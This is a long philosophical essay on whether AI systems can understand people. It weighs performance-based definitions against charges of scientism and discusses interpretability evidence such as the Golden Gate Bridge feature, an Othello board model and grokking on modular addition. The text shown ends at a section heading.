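A table could list every possible beginning of an exchange, with a reply to each. If a person always gives the same reply to the same beginning, one possible table contains exactly that person's replies, since the number of beginnings is finite. If the person might answer in several ways, the table can list the answers with their probabilities, as Turing did for π. Looking something up in a table is an algorithm, so some algorithm matches the person's replies, however much understanding went into them. The same is true of everything a person could say in a lifetime, because the number of possibilities would be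 far larger but still finite. The table could also include digital recordings of faces and voices, since those are finite too.

Dreyfus noticed that numbers like these weaken an argument by René Descartes. In 1637 Descartes claimed that a machine could never act sensibly in all the situations of life, because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action and could not hold enough of them. Dreyfus replied that this seems plausible only if the machine has fairly few possible states. A modern computer has so many that it could, in principle, respond to a seemingly unlimited variety of situations.

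The table also shows why Lucas needed a subject such as arithmetic, which has infinitely many statements. Any finite list of questions and answers fits some table, so a finite record of what people have said could never prove that they were doing something uncomputable. If "non-calculative" means that no algorithm could produce the same replies, then the understanding people show in conversations of limited length does not qualify.

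No one could build such a machine, however, because the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, too few to store the table. We also can't work out from the argument which of the possible tables is the right one. A short program can sometimes replace a huge table, as a few lines of code replace a table of sums, but most tables have no such replacement, because there are far more possible tables than short programs. A practical program for human conversation can therefore exist only if conversation is regular enough to allow one.

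Brains are a reason to think that a program of manageable size could produce a person's replies, since a brain produces them and fits inside a skull. If a computer can simulate the relevant processes in the brain, the program doesn't have to be much larger than a detailed description of a brain. Penrose thinks the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate, but his main evidence for this was the argument from Gödel's theorem.

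The table doesn't show that a machine with the right replies would understand anything, either. It is Ned Block's look-up machine with the number of entries specified, and it would contain Asha's sentence about the quiet street along with a great many crueller ones.

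## Do instrumental accounts of understanding rest on scientism?

Anyone who equates understanding with giving the right replies has to say that a big enough look-up table would understand people. Some philosophers think people accept this because of scientism, as in step 3 of the five-step argument. In their view, people who admire science look for something about understanding that they can count, find successful performance, and conclude that there is nothing else to understanding.

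Suppose Nadia trains volunteers for a telephone helpline. A widower rings to ask how to get limescale out of a kettle, and mentions that his wife used to do it. Nadia can't listen in on every call, so she has actors record calls like this one and asks new volunteers why the caller rang, what he would probably say next and what would help him. Those who answer well can start taking calls. Her test is instrumental because it measures success at tasks, but it isn't obvious that she has to believe anything scientistic to use it.

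### What critics mean by the word

Beale (2017), in *Wittgenstein's Anti-scientistic Worldview*, separates a claim about knowledge from a claim about method. The claim about knowledge is that all genuine knowledge is scientific or reducible to science, or at least that scientific knowledge matters far more than any other kind. The claim about method is that the scientific method is the only proper way to find things out, or by far the most important one. Beale also quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who in 1942 used "scientism" for the "slavish imitation of the method and language of Science" in other fields.

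These accusations need different evidence. A literary critic who fills an article with "data" and "results" may be guilty of Hayek's kind of scientism and still believe that poems teach us more than physics does. To show that someone thinks only science gives knowledge, we have to know what they believe.

### Reason as a tool

In *Eclipse of Reason*, Max Horkheimer (1947), a founder of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, traces the problem to a change in what people mean by reason. He describes *subjective* reason as calculating probabilities to choose the means most likely to achieve ends that people take for granted. *Objective* reason also includes judging the ends. Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists thought that the world had a rational order, and that a person's life was reasonable to the extent that it fitted this order. They considered calculation only a small part of reason.

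With subjective reason, Nadia can work out how to shorten calls, but she can ask whether they *ought* to be shorter only as a means to something else, such as answering more of them. Horkheimer's main worry was political. If reason can only find means, nobody can give a reason why justice is better than oppression, and a powerful group with a good chance of setting up a dictatorship would be foolish not to try. He thought that the average modern intellectual recognised only one authority, science, understood as classifying facts and calculating probabilities.

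Horkheimer makes a good case that people need to reason about ends, but someone could agree with him and still hold an instrumental account of understanding. Nadia might believe that kindness is good in itself and that understanding a caller amounts to being able to tell what he will say and what will help him. Horkheimer also has trouble saying what should replace subjective reason, since he admits that the concepts of objective reason sound mythological today.

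Jürgen Habermas, a member of the Frankfurt School's next generation, made the charge more precise. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), he defined scientism as "science's belief in itself", the conviction that knowledge is identical with science, when science is only one possible form of it. He argued that three lasting human interests guide inquiry, each producing its own kind of knowledge.

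People have a *technical* interest in predicting and controlling natural processes, because they have to work to survive, and the natural sciences serve this interest. They have a *practical* interest in understanding one another, because they have to live together, and historians and interpreters of texts serve this interest. They also have an *emancipatory* interest in freeing themselves from constraints that they mistake for facts of nature. Habermas's models for the inquiry that serves this last interest were psychoanalysis and the criticism of ideology.

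Nadia serves the technical interest when she forecasts how many people will ring on Christmas Day, and the practical interest when she asks why the widower mentioned his wife. If he comes to see that his shame at being lonely is learned and that he can give it up, the call has also served the emancipatory interest. In these terms, an instrumental account takes the standard that suits the forecast and applies it to the question about the widower. Habermas accepted the technical interest but objected to people forgetting the other two.

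But the interests overlap. Nadia would worry about a volunteer who claimed to understand the callers but was surprised by everything they said. Weber had made a similar point when he required interpretations to fit what people generally go on to do. So Nadia can use prediction to *check* whether a volunteer understands callers without thinking that she wants to understand them in order to predict them.

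### The method of science in the wrong place

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in 1933, Wittgenstein complained that philosophers "constantly see the method of science before their eyes" and can't resist answering questions the way science does. He thought they wanted a general theory of meaning or understanding because scientists explain many cases by a few general laws. In his view, they should instead describe how people use these words.

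Beale links this to Wittgenstein's idea of understanding as "seeing connections", which we do by arranging what we already know, without new discoveries. Wittgenstein took the idea partly from the historian Oswald Spengler, who thought that we understand Napoleon by comparing him with Alexander the Great and misunderstand him if we compare him with Julius Caesar.

Wittgenstein's biographer Ray Monk presents understanding without theory as an alternative to scientism, which he defines as the view that every intelligible question has a scientific solution or none at all. Monk (1999), in *Wittgenstein's forgotten lesson*, calls scientific understanding theoretical because it depends on constructing and testing hypotheses, whereas he thinks we understand a poem, a tune or a person without a theory. Understanding someone includes, for example, being able to tell whether he means what he says,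 and we may do this from a glance or a tone of voice that we couldn't describe. Even if Roger Penrose were right that consciousness arises from quantum events in a protein in the brain, Monk doubts that we would understand ourselves any better, just as studying acoustics doesn't help us understand Beethoven.

This is a good argument against replacing conversation with brain science, but it is much weaker against Nadia's test. Monk says that our criterion for a child's understanding of "put this piece of paper in the bin" is that she behaves appropriately, for instance by doing it. People show that they understand music by playing it expressively or finding the right metaphors. These are all performances. Monk denies that computers understand sentences, because they are not and cannot be participants in the culture the sentences belong to. If so, the right behaviour is not enough, and he needs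 to explain what else the child has that makes her a participant.

Beale also reports the philosopher Warren Goldfarb's view that Wittgenstein's scientistic opponents assume there must be some definite state or process behind understanding, which scientists could examine. The charge of scientism would then apply to people who look for understanding inside a brain or a neural network, because they make this assumption, but not to people who look only at performance.

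Scruton (2013), in *Scientism in the Arts and Humanities*, identifies scientism by how people argue. Scientific thinkers start with a clear question and test an answer against data, whereas scientistic thinkers choose the science first, then redefine the question as one it can answer. His example is a 1999 paper on art by V. S. Ramachandran and William Hirstein. Animals that have learned to respond to something often respond more strongly to an exaggerated version of it, and the two proposed that artists exploit this effect by amplifying the essence of what they depict. Scruton objects that they had reduced art to distortion before they began. He cites the philosopher John Hyman, who argued that their theory explains nothing specific to art.

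Scruton introduces his own view of understanding with Titian's *Venus of Urbino* (1538), which shows a woman on a couch. A machine could reproduce the picture from a digital file that lists the colour of every point on the canvas and never mentions a woman. A human copyist might also reproduce it perfectly while seeing only patches of pigment. Brain scans might show how people see the picture, but a critic tells us how we ought to see it, for example that the woman is looking through us and dreaming of somebody else. Scruton thinks that understanding people likewise has its own standards, which neuroscience cannot replace.

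The copyist shows that someone can succeed at one task and still miss everything that matters about a picture. But he would fail at other tasks, such as answering whether the woman looks more like a wife or a courtesan. If he could answer that question and hundreds like it, with good reasons, we would begin to doubt that he saw only pigment.

### What computers ought not to do

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum brings the charge of scientism against his own profession, attacking what he calls the imperialism of instrumental reason. One of his examples is a group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't think it was enough to oppose the bombing on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

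Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). Angus quotes his conclusion that the limits of computers can be stated only in terms of what they ought to do. Weizenbaum thought people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make computers wise.

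John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book harshly. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that he saw no way to put a bound on how intelligent a computer could become, but that its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs because a computer learns about the world differently from a person. He also denied being against science. He thought that any system of thought, including religion and political dogma, gives people an impoverished view of life if they take it to be the only legitimate one.

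According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy challenged him to "show me a way to knowledge besides science". Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew that his children were his own, and whether he knew it through science. McCarthy could have said that such knowledge also rests on evidence, and that a paternity test would settle any doubt. But if "science" covers every careful use of evidence, then historians are scientists, and so is Nadia when she listens closely to a caller. Scientism in that sense is harmless, because it excludes hardly anything its critics want to protect.

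Weizenbaum opposed computer psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, as lobotomies were supposed to, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects. His objection is about the effect on patients and doesn't depend on whether the computer understands them, so someone with an instrumental account of understanding could accept it.

The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* contrasts two views of intelligence. On the functional view, a system is intelligent if it produces appropriate responses, however it generates them. People who hold this view often presume that the mind's activities can be broken down into digitised steps. On the relational view, intelligence belongs to the whole person, including body and feelings, and people exercise it with and through one another, as when a friend knows the right word to say. The note also uses Thomas Aquinas's distinction between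 *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus*, an intuitive grasp of the truth that precedes and supports argument.

The note warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as nearly the same may lead us to value people for the work they can do, when even an unconscious person has full dignity. This is a reasonable worry about how people might come to think, but it doesn't show that a functional view is false. Someone could believe that a man with advanced dementia no longer understands his visitors and still think he matters as much as they do.

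### The missing premise

None of these writers sets out the charge as an argument against every instrumental account. It would have to run roughly like this:

1. Instrumental accounts define understanding by successful performance.
2. Nobody would define it that way without believing that only what science measures is real or knowable.
3. That belief is false.
4. So instrumental accounts are false.

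The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Oxford University Press' *Artificial Intelligence?* comes close to asserting. The post holds that we can conceive of computers with human understanding only by redefining the term "in functionalist terms", and blames this partly on Alan Turing for reducing intelligence to mathematical problem solving.

Turing is a poor example of the redefining that Scruton describes. He did do something similar in 1950, when he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he found "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with whether a machine could pass his conversational test. But his reason was that we have no better way to tell whether other people think, since we can't observe their thoughts directly either. He also allowed that a machine might fail the test because it thinks very differently from a person, so he wasn't defining thinking as passing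 it.

Turing also imagined conversations that went beyond mathematics. In one exchange, the examiner asks about Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" and suggests "a winter's day" instead. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing relied on a human judge's conversation with the machine, not on a scientific instrument, to find out whether it had understood.

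### Seventy per cent, and nothing ridiculous

A more recent account goes further than Turing's, because it offers an actual definition. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, start by pointing out that people always understand some subject or other. They represent a subject by a set of questions, each with a probability of being asked, and they give every possible answer a score *S* between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0 is *ridiculous*. A person or machine understands the subject if both of these hold:

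average of *S* ≥ PG

probability that *S* = 0 ≤ RID

PG is the passing grade, for which they suggest 0.7. RID is the highest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, which should be tiny. They suggest choosing it so that someone who understands the subject would have, say, a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. This means that

(1 − RID)^100 = 0.95

so RID is about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

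Suppose one of Nadia's volunteers scores 0.9 on 95 per cent of the questions and 0 on the rest, where he gives ridiculous answers, such as that the widower was trying to sell his kettle. His average is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, well above the passing grade, but on this definition he doesn't understand the callers, because one in twenty of his answers is ridiculous. Saying "I don't know" would often have been better, and for some questions it is the best answer.

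We need to ask many questions to be confident that somebody meets the second condition. If none of 1,000 answers is ridiculous, the true rate of ridiculous answers could still be about 3 in 1,000, which is too high. If none of 10,000 is ridiculous, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Having people judge those 10,000 answers at $10 each would cost $100,000. Explanations can reduce the number of questions needed. Someone who shows us a reliable method for multiplication has in effect answered every question about multiplication, provided they really use it.

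Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the language models of the time did not understand any nontrivial subject. So a definition of understanding based purely on performance can still be hard for machines to meet.

They justify treating their test as a definition by citing the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that our conception of a thing's practical effects is our whole conception of the thing. They infer that looking inside a system would tell us nothing useful beyond how well it answers questions. This approach fits Horkheimer's description of pragmatism, the movement Peirce founded, as the philosophy that stresses reason's role as an instrument.

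But Peirce's principle is about practical effects, and scientists don't measure all of those. Leyton-Brown and Shoham themselves say that you can show you understand a person's sorrow with a kind look and a comforting embrace. They add that people use "understanding" in several senses, and that they chose question answering because it was closest to the debate about language models. When a volunteer keeps a promise to ring back, that is a practical effect too. So Peirce's principle is a reason to pay attention to what people do, but not a reason to count only their answers to questions.

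The definition also relies on interpretation, because it takes the scores as given and no instrument could produce them for the call about the kettle. Somebody who understands lonely people has to decide that "he wanted company" is a better answer than "he wanted to descale a kettle". We can use the mathematics to work out how far to trust a sample of such judgements, but not to make them.

One of their arguments does come close to scientism. They set aside accounts of understanding based on a system's internal workings or on what its words refer to, because these are "too ill-defined to be applied rigorously in any setting". This is a good reason to leave such factors out of a test, but a weak reason to think they have no part in understanding, since something can exist before anyone can measure it, as fevers did before thermometers.

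### A test or a theory?

Nadia uses her test as a *working definition*, which people adopt for a purpose and revise when it misleads them. If a volunteer scores 0.9 but callers keep hanging up on him, she will conclude that she left something out, perhaps how he sounds when he is listening.

Suppose the charity's director says that understanding a caller is *nothing more than* scoring well on the test. This is a claim about what understanding is, and it rules out Nadia's discovery, because on this view the volunteer understands the callers if his scores are high, whatever they think of him.

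The director needs an argument for this. If he says that the scores are all anyone can measure, he also has to assume that whatever nobody can measure doesn't exist. That is the belief in step 2, so the charge of scientism is fair. But he could instead argue that every kind of understanding affects what people can do, so a broad enough test would miss nothing. This argument may be wrong, and the difference between answering like a friend and being one is a problem for it. But it doesn't assume that only science gives knowledge.

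### Replies to the charge

Many defenders of instrumental accounts are *naturalists*, who think that people are part of nature and that minds depend on brains. Naturalism is a view about what exists and is compatible with different ways of studying it, so a naturalist need not be scientistic. For example, a historian may be sure that every decision Caesar made depended on his brain and still study his letters, because nobody can examine the brain and the letters are more informative anyway.

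Some philosophers accept the label, including James Ladyman and Don Ross, who called the first chapter of *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) "In Defence of Scientism". They argue against philosophers who rely on intuition to say what the world is fundamentally like, and they want to limit metaphysics to unifying what the sciences have found. A common objection is that scientism refutes itself, because no experiment could show that only science gives knowledge. Ladyman and Ross treat scientism as a stance, more like a policy for inquiry than a belief that needs proof. A policy needs reasons too, but they can point out that physicists have repeatedly overturned intuitions about space, time and matter. That record gives much less reason to distrust what Nadia hears in a caller's voice.

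Alex Rosenberg, who also defends scientism, reaches a more extreme conclusion in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011). He argues that physics rules out thoughts that are *about* anything. If he is right, neither Nadia nor a computer understands the widower in the ordinary sense. So even wholehearted scientism doesn't have to lead to an instrumental account of understanding, since it can instead lead people to deny that anyone understands anything.

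Step 4 would not follow even if step 2 were true. Johannes Kepler looked for the laws of planetary motion partly because he believed God had arranged the planets in musical harmony, and his laws still describe how the planets move. The origin of a view matters most when its supporters have no other reason for it, as when the director relies only on the belief that what can't be measured doesn't exist.

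Defenders can also accuse their critics of protecting human uniqueness by definition. *Artificial Intelligence?* describes human intelligence as an intuitive grasp of meaningful relations that relies on embodied experience, then argues that algorithms have no understanding because they have no body and no world. If "understanding" requires a body by definition, the argument doesn't show what a machine without a body would be unable to grasp. And if machine understanding is a category mistake, as the post also holds, nothing a machine did could count against the view.

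This accusation doesn't apply to every critic. Weizenbaum, for example, set no bound on machine intelligence. A condition that no test of performance could detect can also be legitimate. Marriage is such a condition, because no test of affection could show that two people are married. Critics who use a condition like this should explain why it matters. In the widower's case they can, since he may want to know that somebody has chosen to spend part of the evening listening to him.

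Suppose, finally, that the helpline replaces its volunteers with a program that scores better than any of them, and the director says callers will lose nothing. The scores are good evidence that the program can work out why people ring and what would help them, and accusing the director of scientism does not weaken that evidence. But the scores are not evidence that callers lose nothing else. To find that out, the director would have to tell callers what they had been talking to and then ask them whether they had lost anything. If they said they felt just as well understood as before, a critic might still be right that nobody had understood them. The critic would have to show this from what the program is or how it works, however, and not from the director's reverence for science.

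## Can understanding be defined by what a system does and how it is organised?

Someone who holds a functional account of understanding can deny that a giant look-up table would understand the widower who rang about his kettle. They can say that the table gives the right replies but is organised in the wrong way, because nothing in it corresponds to the widower, his wife or his loneliness. This is the most serious challenge to the five-step argument. On this view, understanding takes more than good performance, and the rest depends on how a system works inside. Algorithms can work inside in many different ways, and if one of them is enough for understanding, the fact that a machine runs an algorithm doesn't show that it lacks understanding.

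To judge the challenge, we need to know what kind of organisation would be enough, and whether any machine has it.

### Two ways to predict a fall

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. So we should ask whether a particular system understands a particular thing, rather than whether language models understand in general. The system might be a type of network, one trained model, that model with a search engine attached, or the model and its user together. The target might be English grammar, a programming language or a person, and understanding a person may require something that understanding a programming language doesn't.

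They imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of observations, and gets 83 per cent of the questions on a test right. EQUATION calculates each answer from a formula:

d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. EQUATION gets only 76 per cent right, because the formula ignores air resistance.

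Suppose LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, and we ask both systems how far a ball falls in 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 metres, which will be roughly right for a heavy ball.

Which system understands falling objects better depends on what understanding is. On a *model-based* account, understanding consists in having the right internal contents, such as a representation of how the parts of the target depend on one another. EQUATION then understands more than LOOK-UP, because it represents distance as growing with the square of the time, while LOOK-UP represents no such connection. But this may not be enough. If neuroscientists found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of a student who usually misapplied it, we would hesitate to say that she understood it.

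On an *ability-based* account, a system's understanding is what it can do. If only the test score counts, LOOK-UP understands more. But researchers usually give tests to find out how a system will handle new cases, and EQUATION does better with those. It is harder to say how far an ability extends. When EQUATION succeeds with steel balls, we might credit it with understanding falling objects in general, or only objects that air hardly slows.

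Chen and colleagues then describe two requirements that someone could add to either account. One, the *history* requirement, is that the system must have acquired its model or ability through suitable contact with the target. LOOK-UP may meet this requirement if people compiled its list by dropping real objects, although that contact would connect it more with those particular falls than with gravity. EQUATION's formula probably also derives from measurements, but the example doesn't specify its origin.

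The other requirement is *experience*. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't felt it. Presumably neither LOOK-UP nor EQUATION feels anything, so this requirement doesn't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues add that people may need to experience love to form a good model of it, in which case the experience would lead to the understanding without being part of it.

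Two scientists can agree about every test result and still disagree about what a system understands, because one defines understanding as good performance and the other treats performance as evidence of something inside the system. The same problem arises with real systems, such as a network that learned to predict taxi routes well without an accurate model of the streets. When researchers reconstructed the map its predictions implied, they found streets that could not exist.

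### Memorising and compressing

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, combines a model with an ability in a single account, which he means to apply to people, machines and groups alike. A system understands some property of a target to the extent that:

1. part of the system is an adequate model of the target;
2. the model tracks the property without memorising it;
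3. stable links, which he calls *bridge principles*, connect the parts of the model with the parts of the target;
4. the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

EQUATION's bridge principles are the procedures that convert a stopwatch reading into t and d into a prediction in metres. Without them, the formula would not be about falling objects. The fourth condition excludes cases where the system contains the information but only an outside researcher could extract it.

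Freeborn makes the second condition precise by comparing lengths. Let L(D) be the length of a full list of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever we still have to write down once we have the hypothesis. The hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Suppose the data are a million measured falls. LOOK-UP stores the whole list, so it compresses nothing, and a second million falls would double the list's length. EQUATION needs one short formula and a set of small corrections for air resistance, and the formula stays the same length however many falls we measure. Memorising is the extreme case, with no compression and no understanding. Most real systems lie between that and a full grasp of the principles.

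Compression is not enough for understanding, because a system can compress the wrong thing. A network might learn to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. So Freeborn also expects a system's predictions to stay correct when we change details that shouldn't matter.

His account fits the way we rank human understanding. Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars had been and could estimate its position between two observations. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a force. Each understood the orbit better than the last. His account also allows for understanding that nobody can put into words, such as a physicist's grasp of a ball's flight when she catches it without calculating.

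Freeborn argues that trained networks often meet his conditions, but that their understanding is usually *fractured*. They rely on many pieces that each work locally, whereas a scientist hopes for a few principles that work everywhere. He sets language models aside because people tend to confuse two questions about them: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world.

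### The bridge, the board and the clock

In 2022 Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that cognitive science had no adequate way to tell whether a language model forms concepts like ours or produces the same results from an enormous number of correlations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since made progress by examining what happens inside networks. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz use results from this field to argue that language models can have three tiers of understanding: of concepts, of facts about the world, and of principles.

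Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers found a *feature*, meaning a pattern of internal activity that the network uses as a unit, for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions of the bridge in other languages, and for a photograph of it. It reached full strength only for that bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

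This was only a correlation, and a thermometer also correlates with the weather without having a concept of it. So the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum. The model's normal answer to a question about its physical form was that it had none. Its answer now was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", followed by a description of its orange colour and its towers. Conversations on any other subject also kept returning to the bridge. The feature therefore helped produce the output. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model had something that works like a concept, because it brought together very different descriptions of one thing and used the result.

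The researchers needed a second network to find this feature. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for many features. No single neuron would then represent the bridge, and the researchers used the second network to separate the features.

Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong. They use it in one argument, that features must be very useful to a model if it keeps them despite the interference that sharing neurons causes. This argument would not work without superposition. The evidence from the bridge experiment would still stand, because changing the feature changed the output, however many neurons were involved.

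The next tier is understanding facts. Some of this looks like simple recall. For example, when the bridge feature is active, a later part of the network activates a feature for being in San Francisco. Tracking facts that change is harder, and the best evidence for it comes from the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square now.

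Researchers trained a small language model on such lists without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data. That opening accounted for a quarter of all possible games. The researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. They then altered this internal record of the board, for example by flipping a disc, and the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

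A look-up table of Othello games would have no such record to alter. But Othello is a closed world with 64 squares, and even there the model seemed to use its record less towards the end of a game, when cruder methods were good enough.

The evidence for understanding principles comes from an even smaller network. Researchers trained it to add numbers that wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon memorised the sums in its training set but did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it suddenly began to get nearly all of the others right. This kind of change is called *grokking*.

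When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had come to treat each number as a turn of a circle. One step is 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.19 degrees, so the sum becomes

55 steps + 71 steps = 175.2° + 226.2° = 401.4°

After a full turn of 360 degrees, 41.4 degrees remain, which is 13 steps. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 is so close that it scores 0.998. To separate them, the network does the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turned twenty times as fast, 14 would score only 0.44, although 19 would score 0.93. Only 13 gets the top score on every circle, so its combined score is the highest.

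The researchers had given the network no information about circles. It changed its method only when they penalised large weights, which favours one compact procedure over thousands of separate records. So during training, the same network went from being like LOOK-UP to being like EQUATION.

Large models use related methods for ordinary addition, but they also store passages of text word for word and rely on rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think we should ask which mechanism a model uses for a given task rather than whether the model as a whole understands.

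A defender of the five-step argument can correctly reply that turning circles and flipping discs are still calculation. But then some calculation amounts to finding out how the parts of something fit together, which is what we took understanding to be. The defender needs to show that understanding people is different. Nothing here rules that out. Researchers have found features for emotional expressions, but a feature for sadness is much less than an understanding of why Joan shut the kitchen window when Walter sang.

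### Excuses for mistakes

Language models also make mistakes that seem impossible for anyone who understands. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that start from such mistakes. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor should suspect she has memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails when we change a trivial detail, we have less reason to think it has the ability we credited it with.

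Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning but point out that mistakes can have other causes. Language models were known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Their input may contain the word as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", so they have no direct access to its letters, and the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor counting. People also make predictable mistakes about things they understand. Many will answer "two" if you ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

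These explanations are useful only if we can test them. For example, we could type "strawberry" with a space after every letter and see whether the model's count improves. Someone who excuses every failure without such a test makes it impossible to refute the claim that models understand.

Other critics argue that a model produces sentences about beliefs and wishes because people wrote such sentences in its training text. Grzankowski and colleagues find that arguments like this tend to assume what they are meant to prove. The training history explains where the sentences came from, but it doesn't show that the model fails to understand them, because Leo's sentences about mushrooms came from other people too.

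They start from the view that we should treat something as having a mind if it behaves as though it does, until we find a good reason not to. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that if we had written to a pen-pal all our lives, it would be arbitrary to deny that he had a mind merely because he turned out to be a machine. They apply this to knowledge, beliefs and desires, which on some theories require little more than coherent behaviour. They are much more cautious about attributing conscious experience to a model, though we expect it of a friend.

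### Where would Alex fit?

All these accounts describe a system that understands something, whereas the tradition behind the five-step argument describes people who understand one another. We can test whether the accounts can include mutual understanding with another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program that acts as a therapist to a patient called Alex. Suppose Alex stops answering her phone whenever her brother is about to visit, and over a year of conversations the program has learned to bring this up gently.

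We could make Alex the target, so that the program understands her if it has a good model of what she dreads or can work out what would help. This definition covers a great deal, but it applies equally well to a biographer's understanding of Caesar. Alex differs from both Caesar and a falling ball in that she can hear the program's account of her and object. She might say that she doesn't mind her brother, only what he will tell their mother. We could require the program to revise its model when she objects, and current systems can do that within a conversation. But a friend who had misjudged Alex would also owe her a change of mind, and having a good model of her doesn't create that obligation.

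We could instead count Alex and the program as one system that understands her anxiety, although neither does alone. Chen and colleagues allow for *distributed* systems of this kind. Freeborn gives the example of a honeybee colony. Bees that have found nectar perform dances that indicate its distance and direction, and other bees in effect average several dances before they set out, so the colony locates the flowers by a calculation that no single bee could do. The idea of a distributed system fits De Jaegher and Di Paolo's view that understanding takes place in the interaction between people. But it also fits Alex and her diary if she discovers the pattern only by reading through a year of entries, even though the diary is not her partner.

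The requirement of history seems to come closer. People do value old friends for the past they share. Chen and colleagues ask us to imagine a second woman, Alex B., whom the program has never met, but who is so similar to Alex that conversations with her would have left it in the same internal state. If we feel that the program understands Alex but not Alex B., we must think that its past matters, since nothing else about it differs.

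Yet if Alex B. sat down at the keyboard tomorrow, the program would help her just as well. Its history seems to determine whom its model is about, not how well it understands. Contact alone is also too little. A neighbour who has watched Alex through her window for a year has plenty of history with her, but that doesn't mean he understands her. We could require a history in which two people have corrected, disappointed and forgiven each other. A program with a memory could take part in the corrections, but it could be disappointed only if something mattered to it, so we would really be requiring experience.

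If Fenoglio is right about standing, people confer it, so we could not find it in the program's model, abilities, past or feelings. We could add it to the framework as another optional requirement, but it may not be part of understanding. A human therapist who loses her licence on Friday understands Alex as well on Saturday as she did on Thursday, although she may no longer treat Alex. Defenders of the tradition could answer that Alex can still reproach her. That is true, but they need to show that being open to reproach is part of understanding Alex, rather than something else Alex wants from the people who understand her.

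Chen and colleagues mention research on an "artificial empathy paradox", in which sympathetic words lose their value for people who learn that a machine produced them. Learning this changes neither the words nor whatever grasp of the situation went into them. Chen and colleagues also suggest that history and experience matter more for therapists, teachers and companions than for tools, where performance may be all we need.

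### A missing capacity?

David Leslie, who works on the ethics of AI, claims that language models lack the *capacity* for intersubjectivity. This is a stronger claim than saying they currently lack standing. A newborn baby can't yet make a promise or accept an apology, but she has the capacity to learn, and people treat her accordingly from the start.

*Psychomatics* (2024) supports a similar view by comparing models with children. Children learn language through constant social and emotional exchange, whereas developers train models on datasets fixed in advance. Models also have no bodies and feel no emotions, so when they produce the sentence "I want to be alive", they have no first-hand knowledge of what it means.

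The comparison of training methods describes how developers have built models so far, and they already adjust models using people's reactions to their answers. It doesn't show that a model could never learn through exchange. The point about emotions is more important, because disappointment and forgiveness seem to require them. But it is hard to establish because, as Chen and colleagues note, researchers have no generally accepted account of experience or way to measure it.

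People who deny that models have such capacities often add that a system that has only learned to predict the next word can only repeat patterns. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reply that this misunderstands what optimisation can produce. They use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that to understand a system such as the brain, we must know what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. Developers choose the training objective, so they know something about the problem, but this doesn't tell them the procedure. The clock network had an extremely simple objective, to give the right number, yet researchers still needed considerable work to discover its procedure.

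This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a system with a simple objective must process information in simple ways. But it gives no reason to think that models are capable of intersubjectivity, since a weather simulation also processes information in complicated ways and nobody could make a promise to one. Keller and Eisenmann don't claim otherwise. They want to leave open the possibility that machines think, without playing down how much machines differ from people.

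### The concept on its travels

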